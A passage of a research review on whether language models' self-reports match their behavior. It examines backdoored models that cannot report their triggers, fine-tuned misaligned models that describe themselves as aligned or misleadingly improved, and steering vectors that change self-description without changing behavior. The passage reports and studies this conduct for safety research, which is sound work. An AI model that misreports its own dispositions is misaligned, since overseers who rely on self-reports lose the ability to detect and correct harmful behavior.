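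The second term can be large for the trigger's key and small for other keys. The model then copies from the trigger when it is present and otherwise behaves much as usual. The researchers suggest that the copied information happens to point toward risk. The backdoor stopped working when they replaced the last token's queries with the original model's in every layer, which supports this explanation.

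The models learned the backdoor but couldn't report it. The researchers asked about it in ten ways and tried both orders of the possible answers. The backdoored models claimed to have a backdoor less often than both the original model and a control model trained with the trigger unrelated to risk. The researchers considered three explanations: the earlier result was luck, Gemma 3 12B was too small, or their code had reversed a sign.

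A reader who seems to have worked on the earlier study offered another explanation. Training might have taught the models to deny having a backdoor, because it taught them to play safe whenever the trigger was absent and having a hidden backdoor sounds unsafe. The researchers replied that they had also tried the original setup, in which the model behaves normally without the trigger. In that setup, the backdoored models claimed a backdoor more often than the control model, but no more often than the original model. The researchers thought this ruled out the possibility that training had reversed the models' reports. But these models had learned the backdoor much less well, so their failure to claim one more often than the original model is weaker evidence.

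Some evidence supports the explanation based on size. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked two backdoored models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to name their own triggers, and both scored zero. Extra training on reversed questions and answers, which Betley and colleagues had found effective for larger models, barely helped. Even the best of 200 guesses overlapped with the true trigger by at most 0.042 on average, where 1 would be perfect. However, Shen and colleagues used more complex backdoors than the earlier study, and naming a trigger is harder than saying whether one exists.

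The shared-latent explanation could also account for the failure. When a question doesn't contain the trigger, attention has nothing to copy, so the push toward risk never occurs and can't affect the answer. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, similarly see no reason to expect the direction behind a hidden behavior to influence a model's self-description. A general question may instead lead the model to repeat the standard claim, learned in earlier training, that it is helpful and harmless.

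If a shared variable produces both the behavior and the report, then including the trigger in the question, as the reader suggested, should make the model call itself risk-seeking. It wouldn't necessarily make the model report a backdoor, because that requires information about the connection between the trigger and the behavior, which a simple push toward risk doesn't contain. If Betley and colleagues' models really could report their backdoors, fine-tuning must have given them access to more than a concept of risk.

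## When do report and behavior come apart after training?

A single vector can change both a model's choices and its self-reports, but ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights at once and could change them by different amounts. Experimenters have tested this by training models in several ways and comparing their behavior with their self-descriptions.

### Making a model harmful and then retraining it

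The best evidence that report and behavior agree comes from Vaugrante and colleagues. They fine-tuned two copies each of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, one on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and the other on insecure code. Both kinds of data cause emergent misalignment. The researchers then retrained the trivia copies on the same questions with correct answers, and the code copies on secure code.

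Each model answered 320 provocative prompts, such as requests for insults or for advice on crime, ten times each. The measure of harm was GPT-4.1's rating of the worst of the ten answers to each prompt. Each model also rated itself on six scales, such as harmless to harmful, in four question formats. In the least direct format, the prompt set a rule that harmless agents answer in French and harmful agents in German, and the score depended on which language the model used.

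Each cell below gives the harm score, then the self-assessment averaged over all six scales. Both run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Stage | Full | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.07, 0.01 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.07, 0.09 |
| After wrong trivia | 0.80, 0.69 | 0.60, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.65 |
| Then correct trivia | 0.18, 0.06 | 0.52, 0.26 | 0.60, 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.41, 0.51 | 0.56, 0.28 | 0.21, 0.35 |
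| Then secure code | 0.17, 0.14 | 0.32, 0.29 | 0.23, 0.23 |

All six harmful copies rated themselves as more harmful than the original models rated themselves, and five of the six rated themselves as less harmful after retraining. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between harm and self-assessment was 0.79. This fits the shared-latent explanation, since wrong answers about trivia don't describe the model. Part of the correlation comes from the three original models, which score low on both measures. Among the 12 fine-tuned models, the averages in the table give a correlation of about 0.67.

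The results for the smaller models are less reassuring. Retraining on correct trivia reversed only about a fifth of the increase in nano's harmfulness, but about nine tenths of the increase in how harmful it rated itself. A developer who asked nano whether the retraining had worked would have received a misleadingly positive answer.

The three mini copies with harm scores between 0.52 and 0.60 allow a stricter test of full sharing, which predicts that equally harmful copies will rate themselves similarly. The copy trained on wrong trivia rated itself at 0.67, but the copy trained on insecure code rated itself at 0.28 and the retrained trivia copy at 0.26. The code copies often gave irrelevant answers, such as pieces of code, so their scores are less reliable. The two trivia copies don't have this problem, and their self-ratings still differ by 0.41. This counts against full sharing but is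 compatible with partial sharing.

A defender of full sharing could reply that the two measures capture different things. The harm score reflects the worst of ten answers, whereas a self-assessment presumably reflects the model's usual behavior. If retraining cut a model's rate of harmful answers from 50% to 10%, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer in ten attempts would fall only from 99.9% to 65%. A self-assessment that followed the usual behavior would then seem to have recovered more than the harm score showed. Averaging the harm ratings over all ten answers would test this.

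Vaugrante and colleagues also asked the models to choose between hypothetical actions, such as telling the truth or misleading people when the truth conflicts with their goals. Retraining on correct trivia cut nano's share of harmful choices from 0.79 to 0.08, similar to the change in its self-assessment. The model's usual tendencies may have recovered. But choosing a hypothetical action is also a kind of self-description, so these choices and the self-assessment may have recovered together while the model's actual behavior did not.

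### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

The worst-of-ten reply is much weaker against the results of Weckauff and colleagues. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and gave each copy 150 pairs of descriptions of AI systems. Each pair described a well-behaved system and a harmful one, and the model had to pick the one it resembled more. For example, one description was of a cautious assistant that challenges stereotypes, and another of one that sees gender equality as unnecessary. The researchers repeated the test on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

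| Fine-tuning data | Qwen picks the harmful system | Qwen's worst-of-ten answers that are harmful | Llama picks the harmful system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% | 1% |
| Security | 0% | 97% | 10% |
| Legal | 0% | 92% | 14% |

The copy trained on insecure code might be justified in reporting that it resembles the well-behaved system. If every question had the same chance of producing a harmful answer, its worst-of-ten rate of 65% would mean that only about 10% of its single answers were harmful. But the same calculation gives about 22% for the legal copy and 30% for the security copy, compared with 18–23% for the three copies that identified with the harmful system. (The true rates are higher if some questions are riskier than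 others.) The security copy therefore seems at least as harmful as those three.

This is the strongest behavioral evidence against full sharing. It doesn't establish strict parallel learning, because the self-descriptions of the other three copies did change. When Weckauff and colleagues had the models rate themselves from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the code, security and legal copies scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. A forced choice can hide a shift of this size, because a model that leans 40% of the way toward the harmful description may still pick the other one every time. Partial sharing fits these results better than full sharing or strict parallel learning.

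The researchers also showed each model one of its own answers beside a substitute and asked which it would be more likely to write. The financial, sports and medical copies picked their own answer 88–99% of the time when it was harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code copy picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful.

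This is weaker evidence of recognition than it seems. The researchers had the original Qwen write a harmless substitute for each harmful answer and a harmful substitute for each harmless one. A model could therefore produce these results by always picking the harmful text, or always the harmless text, without recognizing its own writing. The test does show that the models' self-images are consistent in a second format.

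Tagade and colleagues used a purer test of recognition, in which a model had to tell its own news summaries from those of Anthropic's Claude. Training GPT-4.1 on insecure code reduced its accuracy to about chance. But when they asked the retrained model "Who are you?" 100 times, its answers were still largely consistent and correct. After most other kinds of harmful training, the model claimed many different identities. Training on insecure code seems to leave a model's account of itself unusually intact, even when it removes the model's ability to recognize its own writing.

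### What the nearly perpendicular directions show

Weckauff and colleagues looked for an internal reason for the mismatch. They averaged a model's activations over its harmful answers and over its harmless ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for harmful behavior. They built a direction for self-assessment in the same way, from answers in which the model rated itself as misaligned and answers in which it rated itself as aligned. The cosine similarity between the two directions was close to zero in every model. A classifier trained on the activations to detect either harmful behavior or misaligned self-assessment couldn't reliably detect the other.

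The researchers take this preliminary result as support for the idea that training can strengthen harmful behavior without changing the self-report much. However, the directions were also nearly perpendicular in the three models whose self-reports matched their behavior, so the angle can't explain why self-reports match behavior in only some models.

The method itself may also make the directions perpendicular. The harm direction comes from free-form answers on sensitive topics, while the self-assessment direction comes mostly from single words and numbers. Each direction must partly reflect the text the model was writing, and the two kinds of text have little in common. A variable that influenced both kinds of answer could easily be only a small part of each direction.

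A direction can correlate with a behavior without causing it. *Social Priors* (2026), which examines what models believe about their users, reports directions that tracked those beliefs but didn't causally explain them.

Comparing harm directions between models is more informative. The medical copy's direction had cosine similarities of 0.70–0.72 with those of the legal and security copies, about as high as the similarities among the three copies that called themselves misaligned (0.65–0.81). So the medical and legal copies may have similar internal states when they give harmful answers, although only the medical copy identifies with the harmful system. The difference between them would then be in how they describe themselves.

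In a further experiment, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned some copies on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, then gave them the harmful training. These copies rated themselves as more misaligned than copies given only the harmful training, but their behavior was almost exactly as harmful. This is evidence that some part of the self-report has its own source, and it is better evidence than a comparison between domains because the researchers changed the self-report deliberately.

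### A second variable for self-presentation

The shared-latent explanation can accommodate these results if the self-report has a second input. Let z be the shared disposition toward harm and s a habit of presenting oneself favorably, so that

B = z, R = z − s

Suppose financial and legal training both raise z to 1, but financial training lowers s to 0.1 and legal training leaves it at 0.7. The two models would be equally harmful, but the financial model's self-report would be 0.9 and the legal model's would be 0.3.

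The flattering self-descriptions that Blandfort and Pawar found are independent evidence for something like s. On a scale from 0 to 1, models' estimates of harmful behavior were 0.15 lower when the question was about the model itself than when it was about AI agents in general. For tests of ability, where a high score is good, the estimates were higher when the question was about the model itself, so the models were not just giving lower numbers about themselves.

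In one set of questions about harmful tendencies, models gave the same flat denial whenever they were asked about a named model. When asked about AI agents in general, they gave varied answers that carried some information about the models' real behavior. So a model can have relevant knowledge that it uses to describe AI systems in general but not to describe itself.

These models had no harmful fine-tuning, so the results don't show that s accounts for the difference between the legal copy and the financial one. And if s can take any value, the formula fits every combination of behavior and report, which makes it untestable. An experimenter could make it more testable by asking the legal copy about AI agents in general. If the model has a shared disposition that is masked by a habit of describing itself favorably, its answers about AI agents should become more negative after the legal training,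 even though its answers about itself hardly do. If neither set of answers changes, the disposition probably doesn't affect the model's descriptions at all.

Even if this test succeeded, it would support only partial sharing, because a report that depends on both z and s does not have a single source. The same value of s that hides a mild disposition to harm could also hide a stronger one.

### Asking in the wrong context

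Another reply is that the shared variable may be inactive when the experimenter asks the question. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes copies of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that described the assistant as malicious and evil. This form of inoculation prompting reduces misalignment on standard tests, but the misalignment returned under prompts connected to the coding context. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on a copy trained on secure code.

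Self-reports can depend on context too. When Tagade and colleagues told the model copy they had trained on insecure code to answer "Who are you?" as a Python string, its otherwise intact identity broke down. If they had measured harm in a coding format and identity in plain English, they would have found a mismatch caused by the difference in format.

This reply works less well for the Qwen results. Weckauff and colleagues' harm questions were ordinary questions about social issues, health and similar topics. They contained no code, but the models still gave harmful answers. The two descriptions covered the same subject matter, because the researchers based them on the behavior they had observed. However, the tests differed in the form of the answer, which was a single letter in one and free text in the other. Having the models describe themselves in free text, in separate conversations,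 would remove that difference.

The insecure-code results also seem less contradictory if we separate the trained habit from the more general harm. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* notes that models trained on insecure code can report the habit, but choosing between a harmful and a well-behaved AI system is a question about overall character. Training may have connected the coding habit to a description of that habit but not to a description of the broader harm.

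### When the report needs the words that training suppresses

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a case in which training changed behavior sharply and made the explicit reports worse. Llama 3.1 8B was trained to follow a hidden rule against using garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. One version learned from 900 recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients, for instance butter with olive oil. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for recipes that left out more of the five ingredients. The training prompts never mentioned the rule.

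Agarwal tested both versions on 100 new dishes and repeated the training three times for each.

| Measure | Original | Trained on recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out all five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Names banned ingredients that it avoids (out of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Names at least one banned ingredient that a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The trained models also stopped mentioning the ingredients when they described what a professional chef would use (bottom row). Agarwal concludes that they learned to suppress certain words whoever the sentence was about, and a model that has learned not to write "garlic" can't easily write that it avoids garlic. This could explain, without parallel learning, why the behavior changed and the report didn't.

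On this reading, behavior and report do share something, but training the behavior makes the correct report less likely. In the gradient formula for how training on behavior changes a report, the dot product ∇B · ∇R is negative because each step that makes the word "garlic" less likely in a recipe also makes it less likely in a list of avoided ingredients. Training on risky choices doesn't have this effect, since picking the gamble doesn't make the word "risk-seeking" harder to produce. A fairer test would let the model report the rule without naming the ingredients, for example by giving it a numbered list and asking for the numbers of those it avoids.

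The original model scored 0.48 on explicit reporting but had no rule to report, so that score can't reflect self-knowledge that training destroyed. A perfect score of 5 was rarely possible, because the question was which ingredients a traditional chef would use and the model would not, and few dishes call for all five of garlic, butter, cream, soy sauce and sugar.

Agarwal reports one result that supports self-knowledge. The model was asked which ingredients it would personally use, and its answers were compared, ingredient by ingredient, with what it later put in the recipe. They matched 87.8% of the time. Guessing from each ingredient's overall frequency would have been right 77.4% of the time. Agarwal infers that the model has access to the constraint and fails only when it has to list the constraint.

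This is weak support for the shared-latent explanation. Listing ingredients for a dish is almost the same task as writing the recipe, so a model could do both consistently without any description of its own rule. The model also avoided garlic only 19% of the time in this analysis, which is inconsistent with leaving out all five ingredients in about 90% of cases. The 87.8% may therefore not describe the trained model's usual behavior.

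Two attempts to repair the reports failed. Agarwal added 20 examples of the model naming all five banned ingredients to the training recipes. These examples made up about 2% of the training data, and the explicit reporting score stayed at 0.16. But when told in the prompt that it had been trained to avoid some ingredients, the model named at least one of them 43% of the time, up from 19%.

The other attempt rewarded the model for avoiding the banned ingredients when asked what it would use, and for including them when asked what a chef would use. Throughout training, one reward fell whenever the other rose, and the model ended up using the banned ingredients in almost all its answers. It never learned to treat "I" and "a chef" differently, which a rule about its own behavior would require. These results come from one small model, one domain and one wording of each question, so a larger model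 might learn the distinction.

### Training on descriptions to change behavior

If descriptions and behavior share a variable, training on descriptions should also change behavior. Berglund and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 in 2023 with seven chatbots, including Pangolin, which speaks German, and one that gives a country's calling code.

When fine-tuned on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 acted correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% without fine-tuning. With 300 paraphrases instead, it reached 17%. Adding examples of other chatbots performing other tasks didn't help unless the training data also included paraphrases. On prompts that required combining two facts, the best model reached 9%.

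The models were much better at repeating the descriptions than at acting on them. Given enough training data, even the smallest could recall what a chatbot was supposed to do, but their ability to act on that knowledge improved mainly with model size. So a model can learn to state a description with hardly any effect on its behavior. This looks like parallel learning, at least for small models and plainly worded facts. One objection is that GPT-3 learned about a named third party. A description of Pangolin gives the model no reason to think that it is Pangolin, so poor results don't show that a description of the model itself would have no effect.

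Another of their experiments shows that a description can affect training and then stop mattering. They trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, on the chatbot descriptions and then used reinforcement learning on movie reviews. The reward was up to 1 for a positive review, plus 10 for writing in German. A control model trained without the Pangolin description didn't learn to write in German. The model trained with it, and prompted with Pangolin's name, wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps.

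After this training, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The description had helped the model find the rewarded behavior, but the behavior no longer depended on the description. This is a precedent for the cached-knowledge defense of parallel learning, which holds only if the risk-seeking model's behavior similarly stops depending on its assumption about itself.

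Training on descriptions has since become a standard method. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviors for testing detection methods, used 40,000 generated documents for each behavior. The documents were built around a story in which researchers discover the behavior in a model called PRISM-4. *Social Priors* cites work in which extra pre-training text about misaligned AI produced more misaligned assistants, and extra text about aligned AI produced more aligned ones. These results suggest that training on descriptions of a behavior can produce that behavior, though a document that describes bad conduct in detail may also serve as examples to imitate.

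Tagade and colleagues came closer to testing self-descriptions. They made a copy of GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on unpopular tastes in art and similar matters. They then trained the original model on this copy's answers to questions about itself. The resulting model was slightly more misaligned than the copy, mainly in tests of whether it would disable monitoring or frame a colleague. Training on the original model's self-reports had no such effect.

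This seems to favor a shared variable, but the researchers acknowledge that subliminal learning could also explain it. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's traits from text that shows no visible sign of them, usually when both models come from the same base model. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having an unrelated model rewrite the self-reports, which would keep their meaning but remove most hidden signals.

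Training on self-reports could also protect a model from misalignment. When Tagade and colleagues mixed ordinary self-reports into the training data on unpopular tastes, GPT-4.1 became less misaligned than when they mixed in the same share of general instructions and answers. Extra harmless data alone would have helped about equally in both cases, so learning to describe itself seems to have affected the model's behavior.

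Their interventions on self-description and self-recognition worked worse for insecure code, the dataset that had left the model's account of its identity intact. Partial sharing predicts this if the overlap between report and behavior depends on the training data. Training on the report should then have little effect on the harmful behavior when the harmful training had little effect on the report. But the comparison covers only two datasets, which also differ in many other ways.

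## Are what a model says and what it does controlled by different internal directions?

Comparing a model's reports with its behavior can reveal a mismatch, but not where in the model it arises. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore added the same vector to a model's activations while it played a game and while it filled in a questionnaire. If one internal variable for risk controls both, a vector that changes the model's answers about risk should also change how it plays. They tested this on four open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3), without fine-tuning them.

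### Nine ways to build a risk direction

In the first game, the Columbia Card Task, 32 cards lie face down. The prompt gives the number of loss cards, the points for each safe card and the penalty for a loss card. Turning over a loss card also ends the round. The model outputs in advance how many cards it would turn over, and a higher number means accepting more risk. In the second game, it outputs how many times it would pump a balloon. Each pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point, and a burst wipes out the earnings.

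In one questionnaire, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they would be to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on horse races. The other, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 general personality items, none of which mention risk. The researchers scored the Big Five answers by how closely they matched the profile of human risk-takers, who tend to be outgoing, open to experience and calm, but less agreeable and conscientious than other people.

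They built risk directions by nine methods, mostly from differences between average activations. Five methods use descriptions of people, such as a thrill-seeker and someone who avoids danger. Two use instructions to take or avoid risk in a game. The last two use the model's own choices, comparing rounds in which it would turn over many cards (or pump many times) with rounds in which it would turn over fewer (or pump less).

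The researchers tested each model with a vector added to its middle layers and again with the vector subtracted, and took the difference in answers as the vector's effect. Because any vector disturbs a model somewhat, they also tested eight random vectors per model. An effect counted only if it went in the intended direction and exceeded 3.5 times the standard deviation of the random vectors' effects. The table gives effects in units of that standard deviation. Each case is one vector tested on one model with one game or questionnaire.

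| Source of the direction | Behavior: cases that counted | Behavior: median effect | Self-report: cases that counted | Self-report: median effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of people | 0 of 40 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 31 of 40 | 6.6 to 8.9 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | Few | 1.8 |
| Instructions about the game | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |

Vectors built from descriptions of people changed what the models said about themselves but not how they played. Vectors built from the models' choices did the reverse. When the researchers varied the vectors' strength over a sixteenfold range, no additional group of vectors reliably changed both self-descriptions and play.

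Weak steering doesn't explain the pattern either. The researchers also put the descriptions and instructions into the prompt as plain text, which typically had about eleven times the effect of the vectors at standard strength. Even then, the descriptions of people changed the questionnaire answers far more than they changed play in the games, which accounted for only about 15% of the combined change, compared with about half for the instructions.

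The results for the balloon game are less reliable than those for the card game. The models rarely answered the balloon prompt with a bare number, so the researchers based the balloon results on the roughly 4% of probability that fell on valid answers, compared with 98% for the card game.

### What the choice directions leave out

Vectors built from the models' choices in one game had only 7% as much effect in the other game as vectors built for that game. One vector built from balloon rounds shifted the log-odds of a high answer by 1.63 in the balloon game and by 0.03 in the card game. Vectors therefore transfer about as poorly between the two games as between games and questionnaires, so the vectors built from choices can't represent a general taste for risk.

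How the vector was built may explain why. For the card game, the researchers ranked 32 boards by how many cards the model would turn over, then subtracted the average activations for the lower half from those for the upper half. The boards differ in their stakes and in how many loss cards they contain, and even a cautious player will turn over more cards when there are few loss cards. The vector may therefore represent something like "this is a good board", in which case adding it would make the model turn over more cards without making it more risk-seeking.

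The same model also faces all 32 boards. If its attitude to risk stays constant, that attitude contributes equally to both averages and disappears in the subtraction. This method would then miss a shared variable for risk even if the model had one, so the failure of these vectors to change self-reports is weak evidence against such a variable.

The description vectors did not change behavior in the games, and this is better evidence because the contrast between bold and cautious people should include whatever the model associates with risk-taking. However, part of the vectors' effect on self-reports comes from the form of the questionnaires. The researchers built directions for surface features, such as the rating format and agreement with the questionnaire's statements, and removed them from the description vectors. About two thirds of the effect remained.

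Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study that found a similar mismatch in people. Self-reported risk-taking was consistent across questionnaires, but behavior in risk games correlated only weakly with the self-reports and from one game to another. A model that learned from human writing might have no single internal variable for risk-taking.

### Removing a direction from the vector or from the computation

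Only the instructions about the game changed both behavior and self-report. They might affect a shared disposition, but an instruction to take maximum risks by turning over as many cards as possible also contains a simple cue to give a high number. To test this, the researchers built a direction from the instructions "Always turn over many cards" and "Always turn over few cards", which don't mention risk. This direction changed the card choices about one and a half times as much as the comparable risk instruction did.

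They then removed twelve such surface directions from the vectors. The instruction vectors kept about two thirds of their effect on self-reports but only 32% of their effect on behavior (95% interval 18% to 47%), and the remaining effect on behavior was too small to count at any strength. The vectors built from the models' choices kept 74% of their effect on behavior.

The 32% figure depends on the method of averaging, and falls to 14% when vectors with larger effects get more weight. The 32% may also be too low, because turning over many cards is how a player takes risks in this game, so removing the idea of "many" removes part of what the instruction was supposed to convey. The test shows that the instruction vectors contain little general risk-taking that can affect the game, but it doesn't show that their original effect was an error.

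Removing a direction from a steering vector tests whether the vector's effect depends on containing that direction. Removing the direction from the activations as the model runs tests whether any later step depends on it, including steps that the vector triggers.

Suppose the activations are two numbers and the steering vector is (1, 0). A later layer copies the first number into the second, and the answer depends only on the second. Setting the second number to zero in the vector changes nothing, because it is already zero, but setting it to zero in the activations at every layer eliminates the vector's effect, because the copied value never reaches the answer.

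When the researchers removed the choice directions from the instruction vectors, the vectors kept all of their effect on the self-report questionnaires (102%). When they removed the same directions from the running computation, only 29% of the effect remained. So the instruction vectors don't need to contain the choice directions to change self-reports, but their effect seems to pass through those directions later in the computation. The same later steps could help produce both the model's choices and its self-reports.

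That shared processing may have nothing to do with risk, because the games and the questionnaires all require a number as the answer. In a related test, the researchers removed the twelve surface directions during the computation, and steering no longer changed self-reports as intended. Removing twelve random directions left almost all of steering's effect intact. But removing the surface directions also changed unsteered models' answers, so it may have damaged their ability to give ratings at all.

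Kocielnik and colleagues do not interpret the drop to 29%. Repeating the removal while steering an unrelated trait that the model also rates with a number, such as politeness, could help explain it. If the effect on politeness ratings also disappeared, the shared steps would probably be ones the model uses to produce numerical answers in general.

### Moving report and behavior in opposite directions

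The researchers also combined vectors that move behavior with vectors that move self-report. Some combinations made a model take more risk and describe itself as more risk-taking. Others moved behavior and self-report in opposite directions, so that a model could describe itself as more cautious while playing more riskily. Both outcomes were common in all four models. Without steering, the models' self-reports matched their play no more often than chance would predict.

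If every vector acted through a single variable that raised both the behavior and the self-report, no combination of vectors could raise one and lower the other. The result therefore rules out a single variable as the only control at the layers where the vectors enter. The behavior and the self-report could still be weakly linked, and there is some evidence that they are, since moving them in opposite directions was harder when the behavior vector alone also moved the self-report in the same direction as the behavior.

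Someone with access to a model's activations could change its self-reports without changing its behavior, or the reverse, which matters to anyone who hopes to monitor models by asking about their dispositions. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend checking self-reports against behavior and, where possible, testing whether anything inside the model makes the two agree.

### Why perpendicular directions can have a common cause

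The directions that changed behavior were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-report, as in Weckauff and colleagues' misaligned models. Behavior and self-report could still share a cause, because a direction in the middle of a network may itself be the effect of something earlier.

Suppose an early layer computes a variable z and writes it into two numbers, a and b. The model's choices depend on a, and its self-reports depend on b. The directions for a and b are perpendicular, so an experimenter can change either output alone by adding a vector after the split. But in normal use, both outputs rise whenever z does.

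Kocielnik and colleagues added their vectors at layers from roughly a quarter to three quarters of the way through each network, so their results provide little evidence about whether there is a common cause before those layers. Their nine methods might also have missed a vector that acted on z itself.

Two perpendicular directions can also interact in later layers, which transform and combine them. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore concludes that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent throughout a network. Even a small overlap can matter. In one of Kocielnik and colleagues' tests, removing a component that made up 5% of an instruction vector's length eliminated 59% of the vector's effect.

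The risk direction also changes with depth. When the researchers built it at different layers, versions two layers apart had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, and versions eight layers apart had a similarity near chance. A model can apparently carry much the same information along nearly perpendicular directions at different layers. The researchers therefore compared different directions only within the same layer, so this change with depth doesn't explain the separation they found between behavior and self-report.

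Given these possibilities, the shared-latent explanation could still be true, but they also make it easy to defend against any negative result. To support the explanation, an experimenter has to find a common cause, change it, and observe a change in both what the model says and what it does.

### A common state that depends on context

In a June 2026 study of 11 models, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues argue that such an upstream state exists. They asked each model what it intended to do in specific tasks, such as how it planned to play the card game, and then observed its behavior. For each model, they varied the temperature (which controls randomness), the random seed, the system prompt and the version of the questionnaire. They then measured whether self-reports and behavior varied together, within one conversation or across separate ones.

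Besides the card game, the tasks covered honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias. The honesty task measured how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy and how it revised that confidence. The sycophancy task measured how often a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing a conflicting opinion. The bias task measured how strongly a model paired social groups with stereotypes. The table's last column gives the correlation between a model's behavior after a questionnaire and its behavior in a fresh conversation.

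| Task | Report and behavior, same conversation | Report and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior across the two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between self-description and behavior disappeared in separate conversations because the behavior changed. The models still described themselves fairly consistently, but whether they gave in to the other opinion depended on whether the questionnaire was in the same conversation. For honesty, most of the link remained. For implicit bias, the link was stable but negative, meaning a model gave more stereotyped answers when it expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias.

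Kocielnik, Han and colleagues conclude that a shared upstream state produces both self-reports and behavior, and that the task determines whether the link between them holds when the context changes. This would fit a variable like z whose effect on behavior is strong in some contexts and much weaker than the prompt's in others.

But their evidence doesn't establish the shared state. The study is correlational, and the researchers had no access to the internals of most of the models. Even the separate conversations had matching system prompts. If a prompt's wording made a model both more careful about its confidence and more inclined to endorse being careful, the two could correlate without a shared internal variable. The researchers argue that the negative link for implicit bias can only come from a common origin in training, but parallel learning would also give the two a common origin there.

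Only two of the eleven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a significantly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behavior in separate conversations. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports more consistent in most cases, but it didn't restore the correlation in any of the other nine. This resembles the steering result, in which descriptions of people changed self-reports without changing play. For risk, the correlation was weak even within one conversation, so both studies suggest that models without special fine-tuning have at most a weak link between what they say about risk and how they play the card game.

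### Why did one trained vector move both?

Wang and colleagues found a single vector that changed both Gemma 3 12B's choices and its self-reports. Their study differs from the steering study in several ways.

| | Steering study | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|
| Weights while the vector acts | Original | Original |
| Source of the vector | Mostly differences between average activations | Optimization on risky or safe choices |
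| Behavior | A number of cards or pumps | A choice between two described options |
| Self-report | Two standard questionnaires | Direct questions about attitudes to risk |
| Result | Vectors mostly move one or the other | One vector moves both |

Kocielnik and colleagues, citing Betley and colleagues' experiment, suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen an initially weak link between self-reports and behavior. This could explain why fine-tuned models report their dispositions better than ordinary ones. But it can't fully explain the trained vector's effects, because Wang and colleagues kept Gemma's weights fixed and trained only the vector. So whatever made the vector produce both risky choices and risk-seeking self-reports was already in the original model.

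Fine-tuning may use an existing link between a model's choices and its reports without strengthening it. Suppose the choice score is c·x and the report score is r·x, where x is the model's activations and c and r are fixed vectors. Adding a constant vector v to x raises the scores by c·v and r·v, but it doesn't change c or r. Any further change to x would then affect the two scores as it would have before. The single-layer adapters that Wang and colleagues examined worked almost like adding a constant vector, so to a first approximation they should leave the strength of the link unchanged. Adapters on every layer could change it, and so could a constant vector large enough to make the later layers respond differently.

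Taking the difference between two averages finds whatever distinguishes two sets of prompts, whether or not it controls the output of interest. It can also cancel out a disposition that is the same in both sets, as the card boards illustrate. Optimization searches directly for a vector that makes the risky answer more probable. Because the gambles cover many subjects, a general preference for risk is one of the few things that would make the risky answer more probable in all of them.

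The forum post *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* reports an averaged vector that changed both choices and self-reports. The vector was an average of the changes that an adapter had learned from the gambles, so training had already selected what it contained. So the problem with averages in the steering study is probably the choice of prompts, and averaging itself may be harmless.

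As Levy objected in reply to the forum post, a single optimized vector can contain separate components for behavior and self-report. Given the gradient argument, a trained vector that changes both is evidence of some overlap, but it doesn't show that one variable accounts for the whole effect.

The two studies also measure different kinds of behavior. In Betley and colleagues' gambles, such as the one about memes, the wording of the risky option states the risk, so a push toward the concept of risk could favor that option directly. In the card game, the options have no descriptions. The model gives a number from 0 to 32, so the push would have to affect how it weighs the stakes or how large a number it gives.

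A one-line gamble may have more in common with a DOSPERT item than with the card game. In both the gamble and the item, the model reads a description of a risky act and answers whether it would do it. The trained vector may therefore connect two kinds of verbal answer about risk, while the steering study compares verbal answers with numerical play. Applying the description vectors to the gambles would test this. If the vectors made the models choose the risky memes and lotteries but had no effect on the card game, the two studies' findings would be largely consistent.

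How the vectors were built and the type of task are more likely explanations than fine-tuning, because the trained vector worked with fixed weights. The studies used different models, though, and Gemma may have a stronger link than the other four.

### An experiment on the strength of the link

To test whether fine-tuning strengthens the link, an experimenter could train two copies of one of the four models on the same gambles, one to always pick the risky option and the other with risky and safe answers assigned at random. The experimenter would then build the same kinds of directions in the original model and both copies, and measure in log-odds how each direction affects both games and both questionnaires.

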